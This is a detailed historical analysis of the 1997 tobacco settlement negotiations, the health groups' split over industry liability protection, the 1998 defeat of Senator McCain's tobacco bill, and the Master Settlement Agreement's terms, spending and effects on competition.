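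On 8 August representatives of eleven groups met to seek a common position. Myers told the White House the same day that nobody supported the agreement exactly as written, but that everyone wanted to build on it and would work to pass a stronger version. The same eleven groups, which did not include the Lung Association, launched ENACT on 1 October. ENACT had 43 members a year later, according to a letter published by the American College of Physicians (1998), but the list no longer included the AMA.

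ENACT's founders agreed on ten elements of a good law, including full FDA authority, uncapped penalties, higher prices and no preemption of stricter state rules. The list did not mention liability. They also released a poll, commissioned by the Campaign, in which 72 percent of 1,000 adults agreed that the country should establish a national tobacco policy now instead of waiting for the lawsuits to end. The poll was weak evidence that the public would accept limits on lawsuits in exchange for such a policy, because the published results include no question about those limits.

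Later that month Koop refused to become ENACT's spokesman. He wrote to Glantz that he could not speak for a programme "that aims so low", according to California Healthline's *Public Health*, which summarised a Washington Post report. Myers replied that ENACT, like Koop and Kessler, had endorsed the proposals Clinton had announced in September. ENACT's published demands were fairly close to those of the Koop-Kessler committee. Both wanted an unrestricted FDA and uncapped penalties. But the committee had pointed to price increases of $2 or more as the way to deter children, while ENACT asked only for a rise "well beyond" the expected 62 cents. Only the committee had defended the right to sue.

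On 22 January 1998, opponents of a trade with the tobacco industry organised as a coalition. Save Lives, Not Tobacco's *Health, Grassroots Groups to Clinton, Congress* (1998) announced that it had more than 200 member groups, including the Lung Association, Nader's Public Citizen, Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights and the National Association of Counties. John Garrison, head of the Lung Association, told reporters that immunity was itself a public health issue.

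### Whether lawsuits were worth more than statutory rules

Garrison's case rested on the fact that lawsuits had already forced the companies to negotiate and uncovered documents that no legislator had managed to obtain. In June the Lung Association had pointed out that lawyers in the Minnesota case had not yet examined hundreds of thousands of papers. It also cited a class action by flight attendants over secondhand smoke as an example of what a ban on such suits would prevent, and argued that the agreement would not require the companies to release any document they had not already produced in litigation.

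Leaders of the American College of Preventive Medicine, a society of doctors who specialise in preventing disease, replied that a few court victories might bring better terms, but defeats would strengthen the industry, and more children would become addicted in the meantime. They also argued that bankrupting the industry would not solve the problem, because the country would still have 46 million smokers who wanted cigarettes, and a bankrupt industry would not pay for health programmes.

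Supporters of a deal tended to overstate the harm of delay. At ENACT's launch, Randolph Smoak of the AMA said that almost 300,000 children had taken their first puff since the settlement was announced, which matches the usual estimate of 3,000 new young smokers a day. But the settlement would not have stopped all of them from starting. If the number who started fell by 17 percent, the drop in teenage smoking that Gravelle had cited, each day of delay would mean about 500 extra smokers, or some 186,000 a year. Advertising limits and education might prevent more. Even at 186,000 a year, waiting for better terms was a serious risk.

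Kessler argued instead that Congress could get most of this benefit without conceding anything to the industry. In 1993 a National Cancer Institute expert panel that included Myers had concluded that a large tax increase might be the most effective single way to reduce smoking. Congress needed nobody's consent to raise a tax, and Kessler said it should now legislate "without asking the industry's permission".

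This argument was strong on taxes but weaker on advertising, because several of the advertising limits depended on the companies waiving their First Amendment rights. Meyer Koplow, a lawyer for the industry, said in February 1998 that the companies would never agree to restrict advertising without protection from lawsuits, according to California Healthline's *Settlement*. Kessler's plan also required Congress to defy the industry, and past Congresses had repeatedly exempted tobacco from safety laws.

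Critics of the deal also undervalued what a statute could give the FDA. The Koop-Kessler committee wanted the agency to "continue" to have full authority, and the Lung Association would accept no change to the agency's existing powers. Both assumed that the FDA's authority was secure, but the industry was still challenging it in court. The Supreme Court later denied that authority, and jury verdicts could not restore it. The AMA, by contrast, had listed confirmation of the FDA's jurisdiction among the advantages of a deal.

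The opponents' best argument was that legal protection for the companies would be hard to take back. Even Richard Corlin of the AMA, who called the agreement a landmark, warned that the companies would have no reason to cooperate once they were protected. "We have to get it right the first time," he said. A weak penalty or a loophole in the advertising rules would remain until Congress chose to fix it, and the health groups could no longer use the threat of ruinous lawsuits to press for a change.

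### Whether a deal would restore the industry's respectability

The Lung Association feared that the public would take a settlement to mean that "all is forgiven" and that smoking was safe. It is hard to see how smokers would have found the terms reassuring, since the companies would have paid for a large advertising campaign against smoking and new warnings would have covered a quarter of the front of each pack.

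A better version of the argument concerned the industry's standing with investors and politicians. With predictable legal costs and some allies among the health charities, the industry might find it easier to resist later restrictions. The American College of Preventive Medicine supported an improved deal but complained that the agreement would secure the companies' survival while leaving the fall in smoking uncertain. Nader warned that the companies were skilled at dividing their opponents, and Philip Morris did have a plan to do so.

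Supporters replied that a solvent company could at least pay for treatment and education, and that penalties would make it pay more if children kept smoking. Steve Duchesne, an industry spokesman, made the same point in February when he asked how ruined companies could meet their obligations. This also supports the critics' case, because payments that depended on cigarette sales would have given governments and health programmes that relied on the money a reason to keep the companies in business. No one had evidence on how large this effect would be, and ENACT's founders preferred to judge a bill by its likely effect on smoking.

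### Who had the right to negotiate for the movement

Nader complained that Myers lacked a mandate and that he kept his participation secret from his colleagues. The second complaint is more damaging. A lawyer does not need a mandate to advise the attorneys general, and the health groups could still oppose any deal. But colleagues who did not know that Myers was taking part could not tell the other negotiators that he did not speak for them.

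The Koop-Kessler committee showed that health groups could work out a position in public, but it was not an elected body. Members of Congress had asked for it, and Koop and Kessler wrote that they had made "hard choices" about which organisations to include. ENACT claimed to represent millions of volunteers and members, and Save Lives, Not Tobacco included more than 200 organisations. Neither coalition had consulted smokers, whose right to sue was at stake.

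Bloch, Daynard and Roemer record the anger over the secret talks in their account of the year, but they were not neutral on the point. Daynard sat on the Koop-Kessler committee and later signed its joint letter to Congress. The three objected that no one could represent such a varied movement. This was sound, but it applied to every coalition that claimed to speak for public health.

Kessler's position avoided the need to negotiate with the companies only where Congress could act without their consent, as it could on taxes and the FDA's powers. The companies had to sign any waiver of their right to challenge advertising limits, so someone still had to decide what to offer them in return.

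### What was owed to smokers abroad

The agreement did nothing about sales in other countries. The Lung Association noted that about 85 percent of the three million yearly tobacco deaths occurred outside the United States, and that the World Health Organization expected ten million deaths a year by 2020. It argued that easing the companies' legal troubles at home would leave them freer to expand elsewhere. Robert Weissman, a Nader ally, made the same case against the states' later settlement, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Health Activists Blast Proposed Tobacco Settlement*.

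Rejecting the deal would not have protected smokers in other countries. The state suits sought to recover the cost of treating Americans, and the companies were expanding abroad while the suits went on. In the same statement as Weissman, the economist Ross Hammond noted that the companies already sold more cigarettes overseas than at home. The critics had a stronger case if they meant that Congress should not give up its leverage without getting something for people abroad in return.

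All three camps called for action on tobacco abroad. The Koop-Kessler committee wanted the United States to support a binding tobacco treaty and stop using trade law to promote cigarette exports. ENACT asked for funding for international programmes and a presidential order barring American officials from interfering with foreign tobacco controls. The American College of Preventive Medicine would not support any settlement without an "absolute commitment" on the issue.

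The health groups differed on how much weight to give a law's effects abroad. ENACT's members promised to judge a law by the lives it would save, but the estimates they publicised concerned American children. The Cancer Society, for example, spoke of saving one million lives through the agreement's education and prevention measures. By ENACT's test, a bill's effect on the rest of the world could matter more than its effect at home. The National Cancer Policy Board's *Taking Action to Reduce Tobacco Use* likewise concluded that national tobacco policy had to look beyond the country's borders.

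### The joint stand of February 1998

On 17 February 1998 Koop and Kessler released a letter to the Republican leaders of Congress, Newt Gingrich and Trent Lott. Representatives of twenty organisations signed it with them. From ENACT's side, Myers, the Cancer Society, the Heart Association and the AMA signed. The Lung Association, Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights and two other members of Save Lives, Not Tobacco also signed, but Glantz and Public Citizen did not.

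The signers asked for a price increase of at least $1.50 a pack, full FDA authority, penalties for each company whose products remained popular with children, and freedom for states and cities to pass stricter rules. Oncology News International's *Health Groups Take United Stand on Tobacco Legislation* says they essentially adopted the Koop-Kessler committee's recommendations. They also opposed immunity for "past, present, or future misdeeds" and wanted to keep every existing legal remedy for both groups and individuals. Kessler told the press conference that there should be "NO settlement, NO deals", and that the groups were in full agreement.

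An earlier draft of the letter shows how much negotiation lay behind this unity. The draft stated its opposition to immunity near the top and warned against covering the industry with a "blanket of financial security". The final letter omitted that warning and put its main objection to immunity under the fifth of eight headings. The signers now gave first priority to passing a comprehensive law that session. They also promised to judge any bill "in its entirety", which was ENACT's test and was not in the draft. The draft had called on Congress to act without negotiating with the industry, but the final letter called on it to avoid "unnecessary concessions".

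Five of the signers stated their reservations in a separate letter to Koop and Kessler on 16 February. The Campaign, the Cancer Society, the Heart Association, the American College of Chest Physicians and the Partnership for Prevention said that the June agreement was not good enough and that they would oppose broad immunity. But they would not promise to reject a bill that would save millions of lives and also dealt with liability "in some limited way". They already supported one such bill, introduced by Senator Kent Conrad, a Democrat, which would stop the federal government from suing to recover its spending on tobacco-related disease. They thought the bill's health measures outweighed that protection for the industry.

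Koop took much the same view when reporters asked him. He said people used "immunity" to mean anything from total protection to a narrow limit, and that he could not support or condemn a proposal until he had seen its wording, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Groups Unite on Tobacco Deal*. Kessler had been stricter that day, saying it was "simply not credible" for Congress to grant any limits on liability.

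The twenty groups jointly refused to support the June agreement as negotiated and gave Congress an agreed list of health measures. They did not agree on what counted as immunity. Under a yearly cap on damages, smokers could still sue and eventually collect, so some signers could accept a cap as a limited measure, while others condemned it as a concession. The signers also did not say what they would do about a strong bill that included a cap, or how Congress could secure the advertising limits if the companies refused to cooperate. Senator John McCain, whose committee would handle much of the legislation, had urged the groups to unite and welcomed their letter, but he had not yet decided whether to limit the companies' liability.

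## The McCain bill and its defeat in 1998

Senator John McCain, an Arizona Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, introduced S. 1415 in November 1997 with one Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. The bill followed the terms of the global settlement, and McCain meant it as a starting point. Some advocates immediately called it too soft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Broad Tobacco Bill Introduced in Senate*. By spring 1998 the bill was so much tougher that the cigarette companies were paying to defeat it.

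### How the terms changed

Early versions of the McCain bill kept much of the legal protection that the companies had negotiated. Voteview's *Key Vote 105th Congress > Senate > Vote 459* (1998) summarises one that would have barred suits based on addiction, capped damages at $6.5 billion a year, restricted the evidence plaintiffs could use and given the companies an antitrust exemption. McCain released a draft for his committee at the end of March, and the Los Angeles Times' *GOP Offers Own Approach to Getting Tough on Tobacco* reports that C. Everett Koop called its programmes to reduce youth smoking "too weak". By then senators had removed the bans on class actions and punitive damages. The committee approved the bill by 19 votes to 1 on 1 April 1998.

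The Finance Committee approved an amended version by 13 to 6 on 14 May. The Commerce Committee and the White House then negotiated further changes before the bill reached the Senate floor. By then it no longer included the antitrust exemption or the protection for the companies' parent corporations. The table compares the floor version with the settlement. Its figures come from *Tobacco Legislation in the 105th Congress* (Redhead and Austin-Lane, 1998), a Congressional Research Service comparison, and from the Commerce Committee's report to the Senate.

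| | Global settlement, June 1997 | McCain bill on the floor, May 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments over 25 years | $368.5 billion | $516 billion |
| Price rise per pack | About 62 cents | About $1.10 over five years |
| FDA authority | Formal rulemaking, with proof that a change would not create a black market; no power to eliminate nicotine for 12 years | A new chapter of the law with a public health standard; Congress would review any move to eliminate nicotine or ban a product |
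| Class actions | Banned | Allowed |
| Punitive damages | Banned for past conduct | Allowed |
| Yearly cap on damages | 33 percent of that year's payment | $8 billion, rising with inflation |

These headline totals do not account for falling sales. The White House Domestic Policy Council's *Comparison of McCain Manager's Amendment, McCain as Amended, Hatch and Settlement* (1998) adjusted for this and put the payments at $267 billion under the settlement and $408 billion under the bill.

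The cap that remained in the bill was worth much less to the companies than the settlement's cap. A year at the settlement's cap would have cost them only about $1 billion extra after deductions. The bill allowed no deduction, so a year at its cap would have cost the full $8 billion, more than the industry's entire 1997 operating profit on American cigarettes, which Bulow and Klemperer put at $7.9 billion.

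The higher price was a smaller threat. Bulow and Klemperer's method for the settlement implies that adding $1.10 to a $2 pack would cut sales by about 22 percent and the companies' annual profit by some $1.7 billion, compared with about $1 billion for a 62-cent increase. Senator John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat who defended the bill alongside McCain, also thought the companies could accept the price. He told the Senate on 21 May that they were already settling with individual states at rates that implied a rise of about $1.10. "What they are fighting about is the liability," he said, in the Congressional Record's *National Tobacco Policy and Youth Smoking Reduction Act* (1998).

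Redhead and Austin-Lane link the internal documents that had come out in the previous few months to lawmakers' growing reluctance to protect the industry. In the same debate, Senator Edward Kennedy, the other Massachusetts Democrat, read aloud a 1981 document in which Philip Morris planners described the teenager as "tomorrow's potential regular customer".

### The companies withdraw

In early April, soon after the committee vote, the companies announced they were withdrawing from negotiations with Congress and the president. According to CancerNetwork's *Senate Bill Prompts Tobacco to Withdraw From Settlement*, the bill would cost them at least $150 billion more than the settlement and did not include the liability limits they had sought. Some people in Congress and the White House thought the companies were bluffing to get the original deal back.

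By 12 April 1998, the tobacco industry's spokesman, J. Phil Carlton, was predicting on television that a public relations campaign would kill the McCain bill. News reports put the campaign's planned budget at up to $50 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Industry Executives Predict Legislative Victory*. The advertisements were under way by 24 April, when Steven Goldstone, the chairman of RJR Nabisco, said he was finished with Washington. "My discussions now are going to be with the American people," he said, according to the Boston Globe's *Tobacco industry launches ads to fight Congress* (1998).

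The campaign called the bill a huge tax increase that would create new federal bureaucracies and a black market in cigarettes. According to the Media Awareness Project's *Tobacco Companies Target Congress*, industry executives added that people earning $30,000 a year or less would pay most of the tax, and that smugglers would hire gang members to sell to children.

The companies had a fair point about who would pay, but it applied equally to the 62 cents a pack they had accepted in June 1997 in exchange for legal protection.

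The industry spent about $40 million and bought time in 30 to 50 television markets, including states whose senators seemed to lean towards the bill. By comparison, health insurers spent $14 million on their well-known advertisements against President Clinton's health plan in 1994. These figures come from a Wall Street Journal article that the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids (1998), as the Campaign was formally named, attached to a complaint to the Federal Election Commission. The Campaign ran advertisements in which Koop urged viewers to consider who was paying for the industry's message, but it could afford far fewer.

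### The fight over the liability cap

The Senate considered the price of cigarettes first, and on 20 May it rejected Kennedy's proposal to raise it by $1.50 a pack, the minimum that twenty health groups had jointly requested in February. It also set aside an amendment by John Ashcroft, a Republican, that would have removed the industry payments.

The next day the Senate took up an amendment by Judd Gregg, a Republican, and Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, to remove the companies' remaining legal protection, the cap on payments. Kerry argued against the amendment, saying the cap would delay some payments but cancel none. To qualify for the cap, a company would have to sign a consent decree accepting the advertising limits and the penalties for missing the youth smoking targets. Kerry saw no reason for any company to sign without the cap, and he expected companies to challenge the penalties in court.

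Kennedy spoke in favour of the amendment. He objected that the cap covered future as well as past misconduct and would therefore weaken one of the main deterrents to wrongdoing. Some supporters of the cap said that damages would never reach $8 billion. Kennedy argued that the cap was unnecessary if they were right, and that if damages did reach it, shareholders would keep money that should have gone to sick smokers.

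A motion to kill the Gregg-Leahy amendment failed by 37 to 61, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 443* (1998). The vote showed that most senators would not defend the cap that the amendment was meant to remove. It is less clear whether the Senate ever formally adopted the amendment. The Congressional Record still listed it as pending on 5 June. In August, Redhead and Austin-Lane left it off their list of seven adopted amendments and described the cap as still in the bill, but the Domestic Policy Council recorded the cap as struck.

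Kerry was probably right about the consequence. The bill wrote the FDA's 1996 advertising rules into law, but the further limits depended on the companies voluntarily signing an agreement. They had already walked out, and the Senate was now removing their last incentive to return.

### Tax cuts, drugs and farmers

Most of the seven adopted amendments had little to do with smoking. Phil Gramm, a Texas Republican, won a tax cut for married couples earning less than $50,000 and for self-employed people who bought health insurance, which would cost $16 billion over the first four years and $30 billion over the next five. An amendment by the Republicans Paul Coverdell and Larry Craig directed money to fighting illegal drugs, banned federal funding of needle exchanges and encouraged states to test teenagers for drugs before licensing them to drive. The Republican leader, Trent Lott, had called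 the drug provision essential to the bill's passage, and a narrower Democratic version lost by 45 to 53, according to California Healthline. Other amendments set aside money for veterans' health care and child care, limited lawyers' fees, and ended the tax deduction for tobacco advertising.

The same tobacco money would first pay for the tax cut and the veterans' programme. The Domestic Policy Council calculated that public health programmes would get $9 billion over five years instead of $13 billion. Medical research would also lose $4 billion, and the states' share would fall from $24 billion to $16 billion.

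An amendment by Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, raised the ten-year target for cutting youth smoking from 60 to 67 percent. It also halved the maximum penalty on the industry, to $2 billion a year, and replaced a modest penalty on individual companies with one of up to $5 billion. The health groups had requested a company penalty of this kind in February.

The Senate never resolved what to do for tobacco farmers. The bill contained two incompatible plans. Wendell Ford, a Kentucky Democrat, proposed spending $28.5 billion over 25 years and largely keeping the federal price support programme. Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, proposed ending the programme and buying farmers out for $18 billion.

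### The votes of June

Senators can prolong a debate indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 vote for cloture, a motion to end it. The bill's supporters lost a cloture vote on 9 June and another, by 43 to 56, on 11 June. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids dismissed the first vote as a partisan dispute about procedure.

On 17 June, after four weeks of debate, 57 senators voted for cloture and 42 against. Ford and Charles Robb of Virginia were the only Democrats to vote no, according to California Healthline's *TOBACCO*. Republicans then objected that the bill broke the budget rules, and its supporters needed 60 votes to set the objection aside. They got 53, with 46 against, and the bill went back to the Commerce Committee without the Senate ever voting on the bill itself.

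The bill came within three votes of cloture but fell seven short on the second vote, on the budget, so at least four senators who were willing to end the debate did not vote to save the bill. The budget hurdle had been known since 2 April, the day after McCain's committee approved the bill, when the Senate voted 57 to 41 to reserve all tobacco settlement revenue for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, and to require 60 votes for any other use.

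### Why the bill failed

Most voters still supported the bill despite the advertising. In a June poll released by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 62 percent of registered voters supported it and 31 percent opposed it. After the defeat, a Wall Street Journal and NBC News poll found that Americans thought, by 56 to 39 percent, that the Senate should have passed it. But 52 percent also said a lawmaker's vote on tobacco would make little difference to their own vote that autumn.

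The industry's money seems to have worked mainly by reassuring senators. On 9 June, conservatives at the Republican senators' weekly lunch handed out a survey in which voters rejected the bill by 57 to 34 percent. According to a Time article attached to the Campaign's complaint, the tobacco industry had helped pay for the survey, and the questions were slanted against the bill. On the day of the final votes, Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, who ran the Republicans' Senate election committee, told his colleagues that the industry would advertise in support of those who voted no. The Campaign argued that this was an illegal corporate contribution. An industry spokesman said the companies had made no final decision about helping particular candidates.

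Campaign donations are weaker evidence. Senators who opposed the bill had received far more tobacco money on average than those who supported it, but companies tend to give to politicians who already agree with them. Several senators who had taken more than $30,000 still voted for the bill.

Republican opposition to the tax is consistent with the final vote, in which Republicans cast 40 of the 42 votes against cloture. According to the Congressional Record for 17 June, McConnell told the Senate that 60 percent of the new tax would fall on people earning less than $30,000. His colleague Don Nickles called the bill "a crummy effort at raising taxes". But nearly every Republican on the Commerce Committee had voted in April for a bill with the same payments, and at least 14 Republicans voted for cloture in June.

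The party's view of the election had changed in between. In Time's account, McConnell hated the bill but told Lott in the spring that Republicans had to pass something. By June he thought his candidates were safe and that defending tobacco would help in close races, such as those in Kentucky and North Carolina. The Duke political scientist John Aldrich likewise thought the bill's chances fell once politicians began to frame it for electoral advantage, according to the Duke Chronicle (1998).

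The amendments gave Republicans a reason to abandon the bill, but they probably lost it few votes. Lott had told the bill's supporters that it would have a better chance if they accepted proposals like Gramm's, and Democrats went along. Support for cloture then rose from 43 votes on 11 June to 57 on 17 June, though some Republicans may have voted no the first time only so that they could still offer amendments. When Lott told Republican senators that day that he was withdrawing the bill, McCain protested that it now contained a tax cut and money for the war on drugs, two of the party's highest priorities. Lott told the public that the bill had "lost sight of the original noble cause" of reducing teenage smoking.

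The events of June give the least support to the explanation that divisions among health groups defeated the bill. The Campaign thanked McCain in newspaper advertisements, while Save Lives, Not Tobacco opposed any legal protection for the industry. But by then the Senate had voted against the cap, their main point of dispute. Lott, McConnell and Nickles attacked the bill over taxes and big government, not over what health groups thought of it.

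Even a united movement would have struggled to find the missing votes. Winning over Ford and Robb would have brought the total for cloture to 59, and ENACT already supported Ford's plan for farmers. Any other votes had to come from Republicans, who had seen that most voters would not punish them for opposing the bill.

Health groups might have had more influence in March, before the companies withdrew. If they had jointly accepted strong liability protection, the industry might have stayed in the negotiations and not spent its $40 million. But the companies left while the bill still contained a yearly cap, so the kind of limited concession that ENACT's members were willing to consider would not have been enough. The groups would probably have had to accept a ban on class actions or much lower payments, and even the Campaign and its closest allies had said in February that they would oppose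 broad immunity.

Even with sixty votes in the Senate, the bill would have had to pass the House of Representatives, which had not agreed on a bill of its own. Its Speaker, Newt Gingrich, had told Lott in early June that House Republicans badly wanted to avoid a fight with their core supporters before the November elections.

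## The 1998 state settlement and the dispute over a lost chance

On 23 November 1998, five months after the McCain bill failed in the Senate, the four largest cigarette companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) with 46 states. The MSA was a contract, so it did not need Congress's approval. Eight attorneys general, led by Christine Gregoire of Washington state, had negotiated it, and the others had one week to decide whether to join. Jeremy Bulow, who had worked with Klemperer on an analysis of the 1997 deal, thought the others had little choice. According to Snyder (2007), Bulow pointed out that smokers in a state that refused would still have paid about $4 a carton towards the settlement, while their state received nothing.

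### What the states obtained

Under the MSA, tobacco companies agreed to pay the states $206 billion over 25 years. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had already settled separately for a total of $36.8 billion. Viscusi and Hersch (2010), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, put the combined charge at about 40 cents a pack. Like the 1997 payments, the MSA payments worked as a tax on each pack. Philip Morris immediately raised its wholesale price by 45 cents a pack, and the other companies soon followed, according to Oncology News International's *Activists Worry That Tobacco Settlement Ceded Too Much*.

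| | Global settlement, June 1997 | MSA, November 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments over 25 years | $368.5 billion | $206 billion, plus $36.8 billion to four other states |
| Charge per pack | About 62 cents | About 40 cents, including the four other states |
| FDA authority | Confirmed, with limits | Not addressed |
| Penalty if youth smoking did not fall enough | Up to $2 billion a year | None |
| Outdoor advertising | Banned | Banned, except for small signs outside shops |
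| Characters in advertising | No cartoons or human figures | No cartoons, but the Marlboro Man could stay |
| Sponsorship | Banned | Limited |
| Class actions | Banned | Allowed |
| Punitive damages | Banned for past conduct | Allowed |
| Money reserved for reducing smoking | At least $1.5 billion a year for advertising and help with quitting | $1.45 billion in total for a national foundation |

The MSA also closed the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research, and barred the companies from lobbying against certain measures to reduce youth smoking. It required them to keep the documents from the lawsuits on a public website for ten years. Stanton Glantz later called these documents the biggest thing to come out of the MSA (Twombly 2004, *Tobacco Settlement Seen as Opportunity Lost To Curb Cigarette Use*).

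The MSA ended only the states' claims, so the companies did not get the protection from private suits that they had sought since 1997. The industry had never paid an individual smoker's claim before the MSA, but juries soon awarded $28 billion to a single smoker and $145 billion in punitive damages in a Florida class action. Courts overturned the largest class awards, including the Florida verdict and one of $10.2 billion in Illinois, but thousands of individual smokers could still use the Florida findings about addiction and misconduct in their own cases.

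Most health groups were disappointed with the agreement. John Garrison of the Lung Association said it conceded far too much to the industry, and ENACT called for a strong national effort to reduce tobacco use. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and others objected that the states did not have to spend any fixed share of the settlement money on reducing smoking.

### How the states spent the money

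According to the opening recitals of the California Attorney General's *Master Settlement Agreement*, the deal would bring the states "significant funding for the advancement of public health". The states spent most of the money on other things. Between fiscal years 2000 and 2005 they allocated $56 billion, including money raised by selling bonds against future payments. Government figures in Viscusi and Hersch's study show that $1.9 billion, or 3.5 percent, went to tobacco control, while 22.9 percent went to fill gaps in state budgets. Tobacco growers and economic development in tobacco regions together received $2.0 billion, slightly more than tobacco control. Kentucky still assigns half its settlement money to agriculture and none specifically to tobacco prevention, according to LexingtonKY.news' *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags*.

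The latest figures are similar. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children* reports that the states will spend $728.6 million on preventing tobacco use and helping people quit in fiscal year 2026. That is 22 percent of what the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends, and only Maine meets the recommended level. It is also 3.4 percent of the $21.7 billion the states will collect from tobacco taxes and the settlements. The settlements account for about $7 billion of that total, according to the Campaign's *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue*, so this spending equals about a tenth of the settlement money. Even without adjusting for inflation, the states are spending less than the $749.7 million the Campaign recorded for 2002.

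The 1997 deal would have reserved about twice as much for these purposes each year as the states have spent in any year. Congress might have diverted that money too, as the Senate began to do when it amended the McCain bill.

The MSA's national foundation did better for a time. It ran the "truth" advertisements, which many public health experts considered the only campaign that had a substantial effect on teenage smoking. But after the first five years, the companies had to keep funding this work only if they held at least 99.05 percent of the cigarette market, and their share was below that.

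By 2005, fifteen states had raised $16 billion by selling tobacco bonds, which gave them a direct interest in the companies' survival. After the Illinois verdict, Philip Morris faced having to post a $12 billion bond to appeal, which put its April 2003 payment to the states in doubt. The states' tobacco bonds lost 20 percent of their value, California cancelled a sale, and New York went ahead with one only after promising to cover any shortfall from general revenue. Critics of the 1997 deal had feared this kind of dependence before there was any evidence of it.

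Glantz saw nothing wrong with using the payments to balance budgets. In Twombly's article, he blamed health groups for treating the money as an entitlement instead of fighting for tobacco control funding on its own merits. He was right that the MSA gave the groups no claim to the money, but that was also a reason to want a federal law that reserved some of it.

### Protection from cheaper rivals

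A company that did not have to pay the 40 cents a pack could undercut those that did. The MSA therefore put pressure on companies outside it and gave its members less reason to compete with one another.

The four companies divided the yearly payments according to their current market shares. A company that won customers from another also took on the payments for those customers, which made price cuts less profitable. Two cigarette wholesalers sued, arguing that the agreement illegally penalised companies for selling more than an agreed amount. According to a brief by the American Antitrust Institute (2001), a court held that the manufacturers were immune under a doctrine that protects efforts to influence government.

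States passed escrow laws, based on a model attached to the MSA, to cover companies that had not signed the agreement. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' summary of the model, such a company had to either join the MSA or deposit in escrow each year as much as it would have paid as a member. The company would get the money back after 25 years unless the money had been needed to pay a judgment or settlement. These terms were milder than the escrow rules proposed in 1997.

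The states had a strong incentive to pass these laws, because MSA companies that lost market share to outsiders could reduce their payments to any state without one. Attorney General Heidi Heitkamp told the North Dakota Legislature that without the law, payments to the state "could go down to zero". An official analysis of the Alaska Legislature's bill said the deposits would provide for future claims and level the playing field. Viscusi and Hersch object that a new company could not have caused any of the past harm for which the states had sued.

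Small companies that joined the settlement within 90 days paid nothing on sales up to their 1998 level or 125 percent of their 1997 level, whichever was higher, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus Brief in Fifth Circuit Tobacco Master Settlement Case*. A paper in the files of Clinton's Domestic Policy Council estimated that this exemption gave the companies, which it called "renegades", a cost advantage of 45 cents a pack. A small company could therefore profit by joining, but it lost the advantage on any sales above its limit.

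The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a cartel that would preserve the largest companies' market share of more than 96 percent. Bulow, who worked at the FTC at the time but was speaking for himself, also said the MSA posed major problems for antitrust regulators.

However, the escrow laws favoured small regional sellers of cheap cigarettes, the companies they were supposed to restrain. In the Maryland General Assembly's wording, a company could reclaim any part of its deposit above the state's share of what it would have paid nationally as a member of the MSA. Maryland's share of the settlement was about 2.3 percent, so a company that sold all its cigarettes there could have recovered almost 98 percent of its deposit, while one that sold across the country might have recovered very little.

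### Prices and market shares

Bulow calculated that the large companies raised prices by about $2 a carton more than they needed to cover the settlement and higher taxes. The extra $2 was roughly equal to the cost of making the cigarettes. Since the settlement charge was about $4 a carton, this implies that prices rose by about 150 percent of the new cost, which is between the two cases of coordinated pricing that FTC staff had modelled for the 1997 deal.

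Ciliberto and Kuminoff (2010), in *Public Policy and Market Competition*, tested whether collusion could explain the increase. They estimated how addicted smokers choose among brands, then predicted the prices companies would charge under different forms of competition. They could not rule out that the companies had colluded on a long-term pricing strategy. This does not prove collusion, because other explanations may also fit the prices, and the test assumes that companies had perfect foresight and that each extra pack always cost the same to produce. *Litigation and the Political Clout of the Tobacco Companies* attributes the increase to the settlement's payment structure and the small number of large sellers.

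Higher prices reduced smoking less than analysts had expected, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. Snyder estimates the MSA's direct effect at 4 percent.

The evidence on market shares fits the cartel charge less well. Viscusi and Hersch collected year-end figures from industry reports, shown below in percent.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris | 49.4 | 50.4 | 48.7 |
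| R.J. Reynolds | 24.0 | 21.5 | 28.2 |
| Brown & Williamson | 15.0 | 10.5 | Merged with Reynolds |
| Lorillard | 9.1 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Commonwealth Brands | Not listed | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Liggett | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Others | 1.2 | 2.5 | 8.2 |

The original four companies and their successors held 97.5 percent of the market in 1998 and 86.1 percent in 2005. Philip Morris kept almost all of its share. Reynolds and Brown & Williamson lost about 11 percentage points between them, partly because Brown & Williamson sold six discount brands to Commonwealth.

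The figures probably exaggerate how suddenly small companies grew. The share of "others" jumped from 2.5 percent in 2003 to 9.7 percent in 2004, while every named company lost share except Reynolds, which gained through its merger. A change in how industry reports counted small sellers could explain this pattern. But the large companies were clearly worried about discount brands, since they were suing to recover $1.3 billion from the states under the clause that compensated them for lost market share.

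Viscusi and Hersch also measured concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results. A higher total means fewer companies dominate the market. The index was almost the same in 1998 (3,327) and 2005 (3,336), but only because the merger of Reynolds and Brown & Williamson offset a decline. When they treated the two as one company throughout, the index fell from 4,066 in 1997 to 3,336 in 2005.

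The large companies responded to the discount brands with coupons, free packs and other price promotions. Such promotions grew from 76 percent of the industry's marketing budget in 1998 to 93 percent in 2005, while spending on outdoor advertising fell from $353 million to $10 million. So the advertising limits did not stop the market from changing, and the escrow laws did not keep cheap brands out. The MSA made it easier for the large companies to raise their prices, but the higher prices also made it easier for discount brands to compete.

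### Pertschuk's case

In *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001), Michael Pertschuk argued that the movement should have accepted a compromise in 1997 or 1998. Washington Monthly quotes him asking how its leaders, "heroes all, nonetheless blew the opportunity of a lifetime". He drew on interviews with Koop, Kessler and other participants, and on advocates' emails. According to Publishers Weekly, he blamed the tobacco industry and its political allies for undermining the McCain bill, but thought the "killing blows" came from the movement's own leaders. In *Announced to Trounced*, Levy (1998), a journalist who covered the settlement for Bloomberg News, likewise concluded that the main participants had put their personal agendas ahead of compromise.

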